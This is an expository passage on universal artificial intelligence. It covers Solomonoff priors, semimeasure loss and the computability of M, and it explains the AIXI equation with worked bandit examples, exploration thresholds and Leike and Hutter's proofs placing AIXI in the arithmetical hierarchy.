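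A constant can still be large. If the toy machine's code for printing zeros had 20 bits instead of two, the error bound on a sequence of zeros would be 13.9 instead of 1.39. Sterkenburg also stresses that the order of choices matters. The difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, but if we fix the string first, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like. Two Solomonoff priors also need not converge to the same predictions on every sequence.

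Averaging over all universal machines still requires a choice, because the average needs its own weights. Young proves that if a program can approach these weights from below, the average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Whether any of these priors should be called "universal" matters more when an agent acts on the prior's predictions.

### Programs that fall silent

On the toy machine, M(000) + M(001) is 3/8, which is less than M(00) = 1/2, because one of the programs prints two zeros and then nothing more. An ordinary probability distribution divides all of a string's probability among its continuations. A semimeasure may lose some of it, so it satisfies only

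ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the difference between the two sides the semimeasure loss. On the toy machine, this loss is 1/8 at the string 00.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can identify all such programs, so we can't simply filter them out of the mixture. Given any program P, we can write a second program that prints nothing while it runs P and, if P halts, prints zeros forever. The second program is silent exactly when P never halts, so an algorithm that could identify all silent programs would solve the halting problem.

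On a universal machine, some probability goes missing after every string. Wood and colleagues prove this with a program that runs any other program until it has printed n bits, then stops. The combined program is longer than the original by a fixed number of bits plus the K(n) bits that specify n. The missing share at a string of length n is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), which falls only a little faster than 1/n as the string grows.

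The missing probability has two common interpretations. It may be the chance that the sequence really ends, which for an agent would mean death. Or it may stand for ignorance, where the predictor leaves open how to divide the missing share among the possible symbols. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match an actual chance of death. Sterkenburg asks why we should not represent a possible end of the universe by a symbol in the sequence. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. After 00 on the toy machine, this turns 5/8 and 1/8 into 5/6 and 1/6.

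Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, and traces the need for them to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can carry out this construction, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and a mixture of all the computable distributions cannot be computable. The larger class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below avoids this problem because it contains its own mixture, M.

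### Approaching M from below

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a sequence of estimates that never decrease and converge to the true value. To estimate M(x), the program runs the first possible program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on. Whenever a program p finishes printing x, it adds 2^(−length of p) to its estimate.

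The total never exceeds M(x), but, as with the halting problem, we can't tell how much further it will rise. If no probability went missing, the probabilities of all strings of the same length would add up to one, so rising estimates for the other strings would give a falling upper limit on M(x). The program could stop when the total was close enough to that limit. But on a universal machine, the upper limit never falls all the way to M(x), because the silent programs' probability never goes to any string of that length.

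*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of Putnam's construction to prove that no other method can compute M either. Suppose some program could compute M to any accuracy. Then a second program could print a sequence by always choosing a bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. (Rounding raises this threshold slightly, which does not affect the argument.) M would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the sequence is computable, so dominance keeps that probability above a fixed constant. If the second program had 200 bits and the constant were 2^(−200), the contradiction would appear at the 201st bit.

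A prediction requires the ratio M(xa)/M(x), which is harder to approximate than M itself. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that the ratio is limit computable but not lower semicomputable, so a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

Removing the silent programs would make the prior harder to compute. To confirm that a program never falls silent, we would have to solve infinitely many halting problems, checking after each symbol that it prints another. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which the prior without silent programs is not even limit computable.

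Sterkenburg asks why someone willing to accept an incomputable predictor should not use a mixture of only computable distributions, which needs no semimeasures. A program can at least approach M, but Sterkenburg thinks this is of little practical use. We cannot wait forever for each prediction, and any computable rule for when to stop waiting produces a computable predictor, which by Putnam's argument must fail on some computable sequence.

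### Environments that respond to actions

An agent's percepts depend on what it does, so the candidates must now be programs that read the agent's actions as they run. As for AIμ, no percept may depend on later actions. Write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The condition is then

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₖ) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for every k > t.

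The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum over all lower semicomputable environments of this kind:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

We get the same function, up to a constant factor, by summing 2^(−length of p) over every program p that outputs those percepts in response to those actions. ξ includes both environments from the mixture in the lever example, as well as one where the right lever gives a reward only on prime-numbered pulls.

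ξ is lower semicomputable and dominates every environment in the sum. The bound on squared errors carries over too. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof, since they stand as conditions on both sides of every comparison. For a computable environment μ, ξ's probabilities for the next percept therefore converge to those of μ along the history that the agent actually experiences.

ξ gives no probabilities to the actions themselves. It may seem simpler to write actions and percepts as one long sequence and apply M to that. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine this alternative in an environment where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that M gives to the percepts, given the actions, falls towards zero as the history grows. Under ξ it stays above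 a fixed constant, because the copying environment is one of the terms in the sum. When M covers the whole sequence, the actions also count as evidence, so a candidate that happened to predict the agent's past actions gains weight even if it is bad at predicting percepts. The sequences that cause this failure are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent that planned with M would ever produce one.

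Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences where only some of the bits follow a computable rule, for instance where every second bit repeats the one before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the error on the predictable bits goes to zero if we rescale M's probabilities to add up to one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the errors on these bits can still add up without limit. For some rules, there are arbitrarily long strings on which the total error is at least of order log N/(log log N)², where N is the length of the string.

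The squared errors have a finite sum, but the bound on it grows exponentially with k, the length of the program for the rule. The proof compares M with a semimeasure made for that rule. M may be smaller by a factor of about 2ᵏ, and this factor multiplies the error at every predictable bit. When the whole sequence is computable, only the logarithm of the factor enters the bound, so that bound grows in proportion to k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential growth can be avoided for rules in general.

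A better result holds for classification, where the predictor receives an item, guesses which of two classes it belongs to, and then learns the right answer. One example is telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is short, but a realistic probability distribution over films may be very complex, so a bound that depends on the complexity of the whole sequence would be of little use. If the rule runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors is at most on the order of k³(log k)⁴, however complicated the films are. The sum of the errors themselves can still grow without limit, even if the rule puts every item in the same class.

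This problem disappears if the predictor takes the items as given and assigns probabilities only to the classes, as ξ does with actions and percepts. The errors then add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant for any computable rule and any sequence of items.

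## The AIXI equation and what the agent learns

AIXI is AIμ with the universal mixture ξ in place of the true probabilities μ, and Hutter presents this substitution in the Bellman equations as the main idea of the theory. In the notation used for AIμ,

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(hae) ],

where ξ(e | h, a) is the probability that the mixture gives to percept e after history h and action a. V(h) is now the best reward the agent can expect given its uncertainty, which may differ from what it will receive in the real environment. AIXI learns a model of its environment and plans inside it, whereas Kim and Lee have since defined a universal agent that predicts its returns directly.

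### The equation in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, unfolds this recursion and writes ξ as a sum over programs. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the action at step k is

aₖ = arg max over aₖ Σ over eₖ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ over q 2^(−length of q),

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

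The AIXI equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum, over programs, is ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ). U is the universal machine, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of percepts that program q prints when it reads the agent's actions. A 20-bit program contributes 1,024 times as much to the sum as a 30-bit one.

The bracket contains the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. Past rewards are left out because no action can change them. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax calculation from AIμ, and "arg max" selects the action that attains the first maximum.

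Conditioning on the history normally requires dividing by its probability. The equation omits this division because the divisor is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one is best. The equation has no separate learning rule. The past percepts e₁…eₖ₋₁ are part of the sequence that each program must print, so a program that prints any of them incorrectly drops out of the sum. Hutter describes this as learning by elimination.

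All these programs are deterministic, but together they also cover random environments. Suppose a lever pays according to a coin toss. Each possible list of ten payments has its own program, which needs ten extra bits to store the list. Those bits multiply the program's weight by 1/1,024, which is the probability of any particular result of ten fair tosses.

The designer still has to choose the lifetime, the universal machine, and the finite sets of actions and percepts. The equation then determines every action except in ties, which any rule can break. Hutter regards the planning horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice and expects the universal machine to matter only slightly, but Leike later showed that some universal machines are very bad choices.

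### One cycle

We can follow one cycle with a mixture of three candidate environments. The agent has two arms to pull. The first arm always pays 0.5 in all three environments, but the second arm's payoff differs. In the environment with code 0, it always pays 1. In the one with code 10, it pays 1 on odd-numbered pulls and 0 on even-numbered ones. In the one with code 11, it pays 1 or 0 according to a fair coin. The code lengths give these environments prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

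Suppose the agent has a lifetime of three steps and has pulled the second arm once, for a reward of 1. It begins the next cycle by updating its weights with Bayes' rule, as in the example of the two coins. The mixture gave the reward a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. The update therefore multiplies the weights of the two candidates that gave the reward probability 1 by 8/7, and the coin's weight by 4/7.

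| Payments from the second arm | Always pays | Pays on odd pulls | Fair coin | Chance that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1, 1 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |

Next the agent plans its last two steps. If it pulls the second arm again, it receives 1 with probability 9/14. Either result will sharpen its prediction for that arm, and the last pull will return 1 with probability 17/18 after a 1 or 9/10 after a 0. This plan is worth 9/14 × (1 + 17/18) + 5/14 × 9/10, or about 1.57. Pulling the safe arm first is worth 0.5 + 9/14, or about 1.14. So the agent pulls the second arm, the environment returns a reward, and the cycle starts again from one of the last two rows.

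The agent had to work out both of those rows before it knew which one it would need. The tree contains every update the agent might make, and each branch uses the weights the agent would have if it got there. Leike notes that maximising expected reward under the updated weights is therefore the same as maximising it under the prior, conditional on the history. Reaching a history doesn't change what the agent already planned to do there, so in principle AIXI could write down its response to every possible history before its first action. Learning would then consist of finding out which history is the real one. The plan stays the same only if the discounting is consistent over time, unlike the hyperbolic discounting that kept an approximate AIμ postponing its large reward.

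### Belief as part of the state

In the table, the second arm itself does not change from row to row, but its value to the agent changes with what the agent knows. A planner that has to learn must therefore include its own uncertainty in the state, as Bellman had already done in the 1950s.

Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, sort decision problems by how much the decision-maker knows. At the lowest level, each decision has a single, certain result. At the next, results are random but their probabilities are known, as in value iteration. At what they call the second level, the probabilities are fixed but unknown. The decision-maker then needs a prior estimate of them and a rule for revising it. The state becomes a pair made up of the physical state p and an "information pattern" G, the current estimate of the unknown probabilities. If f_N is the best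 expected result with N stages left, then

f_N(p, G) = max over q of the average of f_(N−1)(w, H),

where q is the decision, w is the physical state that results, and H is the estimate after the decision-maker has seen w. The average uses the probabilities in G. This is Bellman's recursion again, except that w now also serves as evidence.

G is itself a function, and a computer can't store a table with one row for every possible function. Bellman and Kalaba get around this in an example where a controller tries to keep a number close to zero. At each step the controller adds a correction of limited size, and a random disturbance adds 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. After m ones and n zeros, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate of that probability whatever order they came in, so the state needs only three numbers: the current value, m and n. If every probability was equally likely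 at the start, the chance that the next disturbance is a 1 is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), which is 2/3 after three ones and a zero. Ten disturbances can form 1,024 sequences but only 11 pairs of counts.

A second paper from that year, *On Adaptive Control Processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959), proposes finding solutions mainly with high-speed computers, since exact formulas are available only occasionally. Bellman's book *Adaptive Control Processes* (Bellman, 1961, reissued in 2015) then covered deterministic, random and adaptive processes with a single method. A later RAND memorandum, *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, calls the physical state together with the best current estimates of whatever is unknown the "generalized state". It allows a state to include whole probability distributions and past histories, as AIXI's does, and it treats the effort of gathering information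 as part of the decision. It also warns that routine numerical methods fail when the state has around ten dimensions or includes functions.

Reinforcement learning researchers now call one version of this problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent is in a finite Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities, and its planning state is the current state plus a count of every transition it has seen. The dynamics of these planning states are known, because the agent can work out how each possible transition would change its counts. But there are infinitely many planning states, because the counts can grow forever. For independent arms with unknown payment probabilities, Leike credits Gittins with a 1979 breakthrough, a method that finds the optimal policy by calculating one number for each arm separately.

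AIXI's information pattern is a weight for every program, and in general no short list of counts can summarise these weights. The complete history, together with the prior, determines all of them. It also determines what each program will do next, which the weights alone do not. In the three-candidate example, the agent needs to know both how likely the arm is to pay on odd pulls and whether its next pull is odd or even. The complete history therefore includes both parts of Bellman and Kalaba's pair.

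### When an untried arm is worth a pull

Because belief is part of the state, the agent can calculate the value of information. Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried arm gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. The agent assigns prior weight w to the version that always gives 1, and ten steps remain.

One pull of the untried arm settles the question. If it pays, the agent keeps pulling it and collects 10 in total. If not, the agent goes back to the safe arm for the other nine steps and collects 4.5. Trying the arm is therefore worth

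10w + 4.5(1 − w) = 4.5 + 5.5w,

compared with 5 for staying with the safe arm. Trying it is better exactly when w is greater than 1/11.

At w = 0.2, trying the arm is worth 5.6. An agent that maximised only its next reward would refuse, since the untried arm gives 0.2 on average and the safe one gives 0.5. The first pull loses 0.3 on average, but with probability 0.2 it leads to nine more steps that each give 0.5 more than the safe arm. Those steps add 0.9 on average, so the agent gains 0.6 overall. An agent that already knew which kind of arm it had would expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The difference of 0.4 arises because the uninformed agent has a 0.8 chance of losing 0.5 on the first pull. Leike proves the general rule that the value of acting under a mixture is never more than the average of what informed agents would get in each candidate environment.

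Many reinforcement learning programs add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. AIXI has no such bonus. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. If a third arm gave no reward and showed a new random pattern at each pull, a novelty bonus could keep an agent pulling it indefinitely, but AIXI would have no reason to.

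But the agent can be certain enough not to explore while still well short of knowing the truth. At w = 0.05, trying the arm is worth 4.775 and staying with the safe arm is worth 5, so the agent pulls the safe arm. The safe arm pays 0.5 whichever kind the other arm is, so pulling it leaves w at 0.05. With n steps left, the other arm is worth trying only if w exceeds 1/(n + 1). This threshold rises as n falls, so the agent will never try the arm. If the untried arm does pay 1, the agent never finds out and collects 5 instead of 10.

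A longer future makes the agent more willing to explore. With twenty steps left, the threshold is 1/21, which w = 0.05 just exceeds. An unlimited future with discounting still has a threshold, (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is again 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. This threshold doesn't change with time, because the agent always has the same amount of discounted future ahead. At γ = 0.9, w = 0.05 is below the threshold, so the agent pulls the safe arm forever.

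For AIXI, w depends on program lengths. If these two environments were the only candidates, and the program for the one with the paying arm were j bits longer than the other program, w would be 1/(1 + 2ʲ). The agent would try the arm if j were 3, which gives w = 1/9, but would never try it if j were 4, which gives w = 1/17.

### What the agent's estimates converge to

AIXI's general learning guarantee allows for this failure. It concerns the agent's estimate of the value of the policy that it actually follows. Take any policy π and any environment μ in the mixture, and let the agent follow π in μ. With probability one, as the history h grows,

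Vξ(π, h) − Vμ(π, h) → 0.

Here Vξ(π, h) is the value the mixture predicts for continuing with π, and Vμ(π, h) is the true value. As with AIμ, multiplying by 1 − γ keeps both between 0 and 1. Leike calls the result on-policy value convergence and proves it for any policy, including AIXI's own.

The proof starts from dominance, which holds for histories under any policy as it does for strings. It then applies a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses. By this theorem, if one distribution dominates another and the data come from the second, their predictions converge, both for the next percept and for entire futures. They converge in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Finally, a value is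 the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if two distributions differ by at most 0.01 on every event, the values they predict differ by at most 0.01.

Predictions about entire futures matter because small errors at many later steps could add up. But with geometric discounting the effective horizon is constant, and Leike shows that convergence of the predictions over any fixed number of steps ahead is then enough. Leike notes that Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, where the expected error goes to zero but the error along a single history may not.

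The guarantee does not imply that the policy is good. Suppose again that γ = 0.9, w = 0.05 and the untried arm always pays 1. Without the factor 1 − γ, the agent's estimate for its own policy is 5, which is correct from the first step. Its estimate for trying the other arm is 4.775, but the true value is 10, and further experience with the safe arm will not change the estimate.

The convergence of ξ to μ does not help here because it applies only to the actions the agent takes. Hutter points out that AIXI's actions can converge to those of AIμ only if the predictions for the alternative actions converge too. He defines a class of "uniform" environments, where the error for any alternative action is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. In these environments AIXI can learn to choose well if its horizon is bounded, but he concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform.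 The two-armed example is not uniform because the error is zero for the safe arm and 0.95 for the untried arm, and any constant times zero is still zero.

An agent that overrates an action tends to correct the mistake, because it takes the action and sees the result. At w = 0.2, for example, an agent whose untried arm gives no reward pulls it once, loses 0.5, and has the right estimate from then on. An agent that underrates an action may never test it.

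Even an agent that keeps trying new actions can learn much more slowly than a predictor. A predictor sees the correct symbol at every step, whether or not it guessed right, but an agent sees only the result of its own action. Hutter gives an example in which one action out of N always gives reward 1 and the rest give 0. This is like a lock with N possible codes. If N is 1,024, specifying the right code takes about ten bits. Solomonoff's predictor has a total error of at most 6.9 on a sequence with a ten-bit program. However the agent chooses which codes to try, there is a right code that it finds only after 1,023 failures. In general, when the program is k bits long, a predictor's errors are at most proportional to k, but an agent may make about 2ᵏ errors.

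Hutter's remedy is to give the agent information about the environment in some other way, for example from a teacher. If earlier percepts have revealed all but three bits of the code, only eight possibilities are left, and the agent fails at most seven times before finding the right one.

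## Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine supplies the program lengths. This doesn't follow merely from the fact that no program can compute the probabilities of the universal mixture ξ in the AIXI equation. An agent only needs to know which action is best, and a rough estimate is often enough for that. For example, if one lever is worth about 0.9 and the other about 0.2, the agent can choose between them without more precise values. Leike and Hutter also measured how far from computable several versions of the agent are.

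### A trap for a computable AIXI

The proof assumes that some program computes AIXI's policy and derives a contradiction, as in the proof for the halting problem. Let π be a computable policy that is optimal for ξ. Because π is computable, we can write an environment that runs π on the history so far at every step to compute π's next action. The reward is 0 as long as the agent has always taken the action π would take. If the agent ever takes a different action, the reward is 1 at that step and every later step. The observations are blank.

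This environment, μ, is computable because π is, so it is one of the terms in ξ and has a prior weight w(μ) above zero. The weight may be tiny. If the program for π had 1,000 bits and the rest of the environment added 50 more, w(μ) would be about 2^(−1050). The proof only requires w(μ) to be a fixed positive number.

Now let the agent follow π in μ. Its actions always match the copy's, so it receives 0 at every step, and the true value of π is 0. By on-policy value convergence, the mixture's estimate of the value of π converges to the true value with probability one. Since π and μ are both deterministic, only one history can occur, so the estimate must tend to 0 on that history. Because π is optimal for ξ, this estimate is also the highest value that ξ gives to any policy. At some step t, it falls below w(μ).

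Suppose that the agent took a different action at step t. In μ, it would receive 1 at every step from then on, which is a value of 1 on the scale where all values lie between 0 and 1. Its value under ξ is an average over all environments with their updated weights, and no environment contributes less than zero. The average is therefore at least the updated weight of μ. This weight can't be lower than w(μ), because μ gave probability 1 to every percept so far, and Bayes' rule divides by the probability that the whole mixture gave to those percepts, which is at most 1. Writing h for the history up to step t, we get

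w(μ) > best value under ξ after h ≥ value of deviating after h ≥ w(μ).

No number is smaller than itself, so the program for π cannot exist.

As a simpler example, suppose ξ contained only μ, with weight 0.001, and an environment that always gives a reward of 0, with weight 0.999. Both give a reward of 0 while the agent follows π, so the weights don't change. Following π has value 0 and deviating has value 0.001. An agent that maximizes its value under this mixture will deviate at once, so π is not the optimal policy.

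The argument does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. It also applies to a Bayesian agent with any other list of environments that includes the agent's own trap. The agent with the two levers was computable because it considered only two environments, and neither simulated the agent. AIXI's list contains every computable environment, so it would contain the trap if AIXI were computable. Since AIXI is not computable, its trap isn't either, so ξ has no term for it, and AIXI would never receive any reward there.

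But the proof requires π to be exactly optimal. An agent that is allowed to fall short of the best value by up to ε can ignore the trap when w(μ) is small enough compared with ε. For ε-optimal AIXI, Leike and Hutter prove incomputability only for particular universal machines.

For any single finite lifetime, AIXI is computable in a trivial sense. An agent that lives for ten steps can meet only finitely many histories, so some program contains a list of the right action for each one. But we have no general method for finding the right list, just as we have none for telling which of two one-line programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", correctly answers whether a particular program halts. Leike and Hutter therefore ask whether a single program can take any lifetime as input and return the optimal policy for it. They show that none can, using the same argument with a lifetime longer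 than t.

### Counting quantifiers

The proof shows that AIXI is not computable, but not how far from computable it is. Leike and Hutter measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies yes-or-no questions by the quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") in their definitions.

A program halts if there is a number k such that it has stopped after k steps. We can check any given k by running the program, so the only difficulty is that k could be any number. Questions of this form belong to the level Σ₁. A program runs forever if, for every k, it is still running after k steps, which is the form of a Π₁ question. Whether a program prints infinitely many symbols is a Π₂ question because it takes two quantifiers: for every j, there is a k such that the program has printed at least j symbols after k steps. Whether it prints only finitely many is a Σ₂ question.

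The letter is Σ if "there is" comes first and Π if "for every" comes first, and the number counts the alternations between the two phrases. A question that we can write in both forms at the same level belongs to Δ at that level.

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | Both of the next two forms | Is the table within 0.01 of the true values after 66 sweeps? |
| Σ₁ | There is a k such that … | Does this program halt? |
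| Π₁ | For every k … | Does this program run forever? |
| Δ₂ | Both of the next two forms | Is the probability that M gives to the next symbol above 0.7? |
| Σ₂ | There is a j such that for every k … | Does this program print only finitely many symbols? |
| Π₂ | For every j there is a k such that … | Does this program print symbols forever? |

Δ₁ contains exactly the computable questions. A question in Δ₁ is both Σ₁ and Π₁, so one search ends if the answer is yes and another ends if it is no. A program can alternate between steps of the two searches, and one of them must finish.

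Δ₂ contains the limit computable questions, which are those for which some program makes guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. For such a question, the answer is yes exactly when there is a j such that every guess after the j-th is yes. Because the guesses settle, the answer is also yes exactly when, for every j, some guess after the j-th is yes. The first form puts the question in Σ₂ and the second puts it in Π₂, so it is in Δ₂. Conversely, every question in Δ₂ is limit computable.

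To place a real-valued function f, such as M, in the arithmetical hierarchy, we ask whether f(x) is greater than a given rational number q. M(x) is greater than q exactly when there is a k such that the program's rising estimate exceeds q after k rounds, so M is in Σ₁, the level of the lower semicomputable functions. For a policy, we ask whether it takes action a after history h.

The levels can also be described using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. A machine with this device could answer every question in Δ₂. It could not compute everything in Δ₃, but it could make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. An ordinary machine can make such guesses only for questions in Δ₂, so Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable. Otherwise, no real program could approach it.

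### The levels of the agents

The table gives Leike and Hutter's 2015 upper and lower bounds on how hard the agent's policy is to compute. "Σ₁-hard" means a program that could look up the agent's actions could solve the halting problem. "Π₂-hard" means such a program could also determine which programs print forever. The two versions of discounted AIXI differ in how they add up rewards.

| Agent | Policy | Upper bound | Lower bound, every universal machine | Lower bound, particular machines |
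|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known environment (AIμ), finite or discounted | Exact | Δ₂ | – | – |
| | ε-optimal | Δ₁ | – | – |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Exact | Δ₃ | Not computable | Σ₁-hard |
| | ε-optimal | Δ₂ | None proved | Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, discounted, iterative value | Exact | Δ₄ | Not computable | Π₂-hard |
| | ε-optimal | Δ₃ | None proved | Π₂-hard |
| AIXI, discounted, recursive value | Exact | Δ₃ | Not computable | Σ₁-hard |
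| | ε-optimal | Δ₂ | None proved | Σ₁-hard |

The upper bounds for AIXI hold on every universal machine, because the proofs use only the fact that ξ is lower semicomputable. The results in the fourth column come from the trap. For each result in the last column, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that gives a large weight to an environment whose best action depends on a hard question. These proofs leave open whether the same results hold for a more ordinary machine.

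The paper's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. The table supports this only for discounted AIXI with the iterative value, on particular machines, where the policy is Π₂-hard and therefore not limit computable (Δ₂). With the recursive value, the upper bound for the exact policy is Δ₃ and the strongest lower bound is Σ₁-hard. These bounds do not rule out a limit computable AIXI, because the halting problem is both Σ₁-hard and limit computable.

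Leike and Hutter revised the results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), a journal article that appeared in 2018. The incomputability theorem is Theorem 14 in the first paper and Theorem 23 in the article, with the same proof. The article uses the recursive value throughout, except in a separate section on the iterative value, so the table no longer needs separate rows for finite and infinite lifetimes. It also corrects a mistake that Manlio Valenti found in the proof of the upper bound for the iterative value. None of the levels in the table changed, but the letters V and W swapped meanings between the two papers. The article's abstract still contains the unqualified claim.

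### When two actions are worth the same

In every row of the table, the upper bound for the exact policy is one level above the bound for the ε-optimal policy because of ties.

Suppose an agent chooses between actions α and β and breaks ties in favor of α. A program can calculate AIμ's values to within a known error, so it can guess α and switch to β only once it has proved that β is worth more. The guess changes at most once, so AIμ is limit computable.

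For AIXI the program has no error bounds and can never prove that β is worth more, so it can only compare the latest estimates of the two values. If the values differ, the estimates eventually reach the right order and stay in it. If the values are equal, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever, and then the program's guesses never settle. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that if the values are in Δₙ, some optimal policy is in Δₙ₊₁.

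For some environments this bound is close to the best possible. Suppose β gives reward 1 at every step from now on, and α does the same if a program P prints at least n symbols. Otherwise α leads to no further percepts and no reward. The agent cannot observe n before choosing, and n is 1, 2, 3, … with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ….

If P prints exactly three symbols, α is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If it prints ten, α is worth 1023/1024. α is worth exactly 1, the same as β, only if P prints forever. An agent that breaks ties in favor of α therefore chooses α exactly when P prints forever, and whether P does so is a Π₂ question. In Leike and Hutter's version, the environment first tosses a coin until it lands on a particular side, and the number of tosses determines which program the agent has to judge, so one environment covers every program.

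This environment is lower semicomputable but not computable, and it is not ξ, so the proof does not apply directly to AIXI. The difficulty also depends on the tie-breaking rule, since an agent that broke ties in favor of β could always choose β in this environment and be optimal without any calculation.

The journal article leaves open whether, for the iterative value, some universal mixture gives AIXI infinitely many ties, and whether some mixture gives it only finitely many. If there were only finitely many, a program could store the right action for each tied history and compare estimates everywhere else, which would lower the upper bound by one level.

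Exact planning is already difficult in partially observable Markov decision processes, a much smaller class of environments where the agent receives only indirect evidence about the current state. Leike cites proofs by Madani and colleagues, the first from 1999, that planning in these environments is undecidable. Leike and Hutter point out that we usually don't mind slightly suboptimal actions, so working out whether two values are exactly equal seems a waste of resources.

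### Rewards in a world that ends

The iterative and recursive values differ because ξ's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one at every step. For AIμ, the probabilities add up to one, so we could move the first reward inside the sum over second percepts without changing the value. Under ξ, the same step discards part of the first reward. The recursion for AIXI and Hutter's one-line equation therefore define slightly different agents.

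The one-line equation multiplies the total reward up to step m by the probability of all the percepts up to step m. For an infinite future, Hutter's original definition takes the limit of this product's expected total as m grows, which is called the iterative value. A future that ends has probability zero beyond its last step, so in the limit none of its rewards count, not even those the agent had already received. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever. The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward, so a reward counts whether or not the world continues afterwards.

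Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with a world that has two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the world continues forever with no further reward. The following values leave out the discount, which affects both actions equally.

| Action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| α: pays 1, then the world ends | 1 | 0 |
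| β: pays ε, then the world continues | ε | ε |

An agent that uses the iterative value takes β even if ε is one millionth. It then collects a millionth of the reward it could have had, so it does not maximize expected reward. Leike and Hutter explain that the definition arose naturally because it extends minimax search from games to environments with chance. A chess program never has to consider that the game may stop producing positions for no reason. For AIμ the two values are the same, since the probabilities of a known environment add up to one.

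The choice also affects computability. Consider an action that pays 1 at every step for as long as a program P keeps printing symbols. If P falls silent, the world ends. The alternative is a safe action that pays 0.5 forever. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the risky action has these values:

| Symbols that P prints | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.271 | 0 |
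| 10 | 0.651 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 1 |

With the iterative value, the risky action is better than the safe one only if P prints forever, which is the Π₂ question again. Accepting a small loss helps with ties but not here, because the values of the two actions always differ by 0.5. With the recursive value, the risky action is better once P has printed seven symbols, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 0.52, which exceeds 0.5. A program can output "safe" and switch to "risky" if the seventh symbol appears. It switches at most once, so this choice is limit computable. Leike and Hutter use an environment of this type, with a universal machine that gives it a large weight, to prove that ε-optimal AIXI with the iterative value is Π₂-hard on some machines.

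The same difference explains the upper bounds. To estimate a recursive value, a program can run more candidate programs and look more steps ahead. Both can only raise its estimate of the total, because rewards are never negative and each reward keeps its own probability, so a single series of rising estimates approaches the total. Dividing the total by the probability of the history gives the value, which, like M's predictions, is limit computable and therefore in Δ₂.

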